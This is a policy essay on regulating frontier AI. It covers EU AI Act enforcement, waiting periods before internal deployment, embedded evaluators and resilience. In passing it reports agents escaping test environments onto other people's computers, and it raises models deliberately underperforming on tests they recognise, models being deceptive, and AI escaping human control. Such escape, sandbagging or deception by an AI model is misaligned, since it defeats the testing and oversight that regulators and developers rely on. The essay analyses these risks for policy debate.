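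Outsiders cannot tell whether the decisions are good. A licensing law would normally set out what a company must prove and how it can appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, a company cannot know in advance which model will cross the threshold, and the public cannot tell a safety decision from a favour or a punishment. A later administration could also stop asking for early access without repealing anything.

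### Europe's early law

Most states are more afraid of regulating AI too much than too little, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. The main exception it names is the European Union, which risked regulating too much. Caution about regulating makes sense for small countries, which usually have to accept rules set by larger markets.

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The draft sorted AI systems by their use, so software for screening job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. This approach works badly for a general-purpose model, which can do both. Legislators had to add separate rules for such models during negotiations, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

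The EU AI Act became enforceable against frontier developers on 2 August 2026, two years after it entered into force. The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

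By then the EU was already revising the Act. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Some of those duties were due in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027, and the rest will start in August 2028. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, starting on 2 December 2026. The EU acted within months on a harm the public could easily see, while delaying duties it had planned years ahead.

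The Act's treatment of internal testing may be a bigger problem. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the escapes from their test environments. Some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

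The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they were running internal tests, while the Commission can argue that the conditions were real because the agents ended up on other people's computers. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest where the summer's incidents happened, because most of its duties are tied to putting a product on the market.

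Legislating early gave the EU officials, procedures and fines that it could later use against a problem the law's drafters had not foreseen. If it had started in 2023, it would probably have had no power to investigate anybody in 2026, so its experience does not show that it should have waited.

### Who knows what the models can do

In Collingridge's account, nobody knows a new technology's effects early on. With frontier AI, some of the effects are known early, but only to the developer, which may use a model internally for weeks before anyone else sees it. A government that wants to act early therefore has to ask for information from the company it might restrict.

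Outside tests help less than one might expect. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR took no payment, but its capability tests had to fit into ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR also did not try to verify whether the model complied with Anthropic's own safety thresholds, though someone who reads that an independent group tested the model could easily assume that METR had checked this.

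Amodei has accepted part of this criticism. Anthropic's risk reports and similar documents run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A company could leave out an embarrassing fact without lying, and Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes Amodei's statement as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

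### Rules that follow capability

Lawmakers can respond to fast change by writing rules that do not name a date or a product. The AI Act tries this by presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can check this number fairly easily, but it goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for the same result halves each year, then after three years a model trained with one eighth of the threshold amount will be as capable as one at the threshold today, but the rule will not cover it.

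A rule based on measured capability avoids that problem. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes one in detail:

1. The developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a new model, which proves later exactly which version it tested.
2. The developer tests the model for a fixed period, 10 days at first and possibly 90 later, and may not use it internally for anything else.
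3. The rule applies only to a model substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait, and only above a minimum level of ability.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named model early to deal with a specific incident.

The third step stops developers from avoiding the wait by releasing many small improvements, each too minor to count. If "substantially" meant 10% and each version was 3% better than the one before, the fourth version would be about 13% better than the last one that waited, so it would have to wait too.

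The rule lets a developer keep training a model during the wait. annawang worried that a ban on training would create an overhang and tempt developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

Capability triggers are hard to measure reliably. A law that took effect at 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would cover Astra under one test setup but not the other. Developers have a reason to prefer the setup with the lower score, and a model that recognises a test might perform badly on purpose. annawang would penalise a developer that wrongly claims its model is exempt, but someone first has to discover the mistake. Capability triggers therefore need outside testers with good access even more than computing thresholds do.

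### Evaluators inside the companies

To reduce dependence on the companies, Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. Anthropic has committed to this unilaterally and begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord encouraged similar steps.

An evaluator inside a company can learn things that a ten-day test would miss, such as whether staff ignored an alarm or cut an investigation short to meet a deadline. But how well this works depends on who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them and what they may publish. METR faced limits of this kind in its longer study of Anthropic.

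Experience in banking suggests that even a firm legal basis is not enough. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but they did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. People who work beside the same colleagues every day may come to share their assumptions. Rotating the evaluators would help. So would requiring them to report serious concerns to a regulator with the power to act, because an evaluator who can only advise may see a problem and be unable to stop it.

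### Amodei's November plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combined several of these ideas into an outline for legislation. It is the most detailed plan for slowing AI that the head of a leading developer has offered. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
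- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A new model with much greater abilities would have to wait before its developer could use it to improve later models.
- The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

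The second part is an alternative to the secretive use of export controls. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for blocking a model, so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in private. The first two parts also cover unreleased models, which would close the gap lawyers see in the EU's AI Act.

The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with no people involved. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and put off training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

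Some critics think these waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape human control. Six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days, and only if the company made no progress during them. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, dropped the no-progress assumption and simulated the rule with the AI Futures Project's latest model.

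| Wait for each new model | Delay if six generations wait and all progress stops | Delay to superintelligence in Gould and Bostock's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 126 days |

The simulated delays are shorter because researchers keep working with the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. TasteVal's trend gives a rough estimate of the gap. If efficiency doubles every three months, a model that came out two months ago is about 63% as efficient as the newest one, so the company keeps working, but more slowly.

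In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, about a third of a year. At that rate, gaining a full year would require a wait of about 174 days. It would probably take longer, because the delay gained per day of waiting seems to fall as waits get longer, from 2.6 days for the 14-day wait to 2.1 for the 60-day wait. These estimates depend on a forecasting model that may be wrong about how AI research speeds up.

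Delaying superintelligence is only part of the benefit. Developers would also have two or three months to find out whether a model was deceptive before it started work on its successor, which could be worthwhile even if superintelligence arrived on the same date.

Häggström's deeper, moral objection is that someone on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever their competitors do. Amodei thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. People who share his view of the risk can reasonably accept a two-week wait, which will seem absurd to anyone who thinks the next few models could kill everyone.

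After the September essay, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why AI companies should police themselves at all, when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei partly answers this in the November plan. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since a single company that defects could endanger the public, and he would give the government power over his own models. The plan still leaves a risk of regulatory capture.

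Few people in power support the plan so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation the new Democratic Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen how their inaction hurt them.

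### Preparing society instead of pacing models

Amodei and Häggström focus on the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this neglects most of what determines AI's effects. Two of them had argued the year before, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change slowly, and think this slower change will set the pace at which AI transforms society.

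In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe, whereas an enthusiast might ignore the trials and a sceptic might treat them as settling the argument.

They treat model alignment as only one of many defences, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Resilience means being able to withstand or recover from an attack, whichever model the attacker used. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better protected against both current and future models. Unlike rules about particular models, resilience does not go out of date when a company releases a new one. It also requires no agreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

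One view is that the gap is growing between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. When frontier agents tried to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected their papers. TasteVal gives this view some support, since the models invented nothing new and did worse without a clear score. But when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the older and newer models lost a similar share of their efficiency. That gives reason to think AI started from further behind on messy problems, but not that it is improving at them more slowly.

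Delay weakens institutional reform as well as legislation, because a country may need years to replace old hospital software or change how it approves medicines. Resilience would also help much more against a criminal with a capable model than against a system that had escaped all human control. Kapoor and colleagues have a strong case if such a system is far away or impossible. If it could arrive in a year or two, resilience is still worth having, but it cannot replace limits on the models.

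### When alarm outruns knowledge

A government that acts too early can also do harm. Kapoor and colleagues think that protecting existing arrangements for their own sake hinders progress. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. A person who cannot afford a lawyer may be worse off with no advice than with imperfect advice from a program.

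Rules made during a scare often remain after it has passed. In August 2006 British police foiled a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and within hours airports banned almost all liquids from hand luggage. Regulators soon allowed small containers, but many airports still enforced that limit almost twenty years later. The ban was a sensible first response to a real plot, but no official wanted to be the one who lifted the rule before an attack. The historian Robert Higgs argued in 1987 that government power generally grows this way, expanding in each crisis and shrinking only part of the way back.

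The March 2023 open letter's proposed pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 might have caused a similar problem if governments had made it permanent. GPT-4 was about 3% as efficient as the human experts on TasteVal, so a law that used it as the threshold would now cover many models that nobody fears. Amodei considers the proposal premature because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents, and he compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Supporters can answer that governments would have used the pause to prepare, which they had mostly failed to do by 2026.

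There is a good argument that regulating too early is safer than regulating too late when the danger is large and the rule imposes little burden, because legislators can repeal a law but cannot undo an extinction. The argument is weaker when the rule delays medicines that would save lives, or when repeal is legally possible but never happens.

An expiry date can help, because the rule then lapses unless legislators vote to keep it. Congress put expiry dates on some of the surveillance powers it granted after the September 2001 attacks, but kept renewing them until 2020, when they lapsed. A date works better if the law also states what evidence would justify renewal. Amodei and annawang both describe how their proposed waiting periods could grow longer. A law based on either proposal would be easier to correct if it also set out which test results would shorten the wait.
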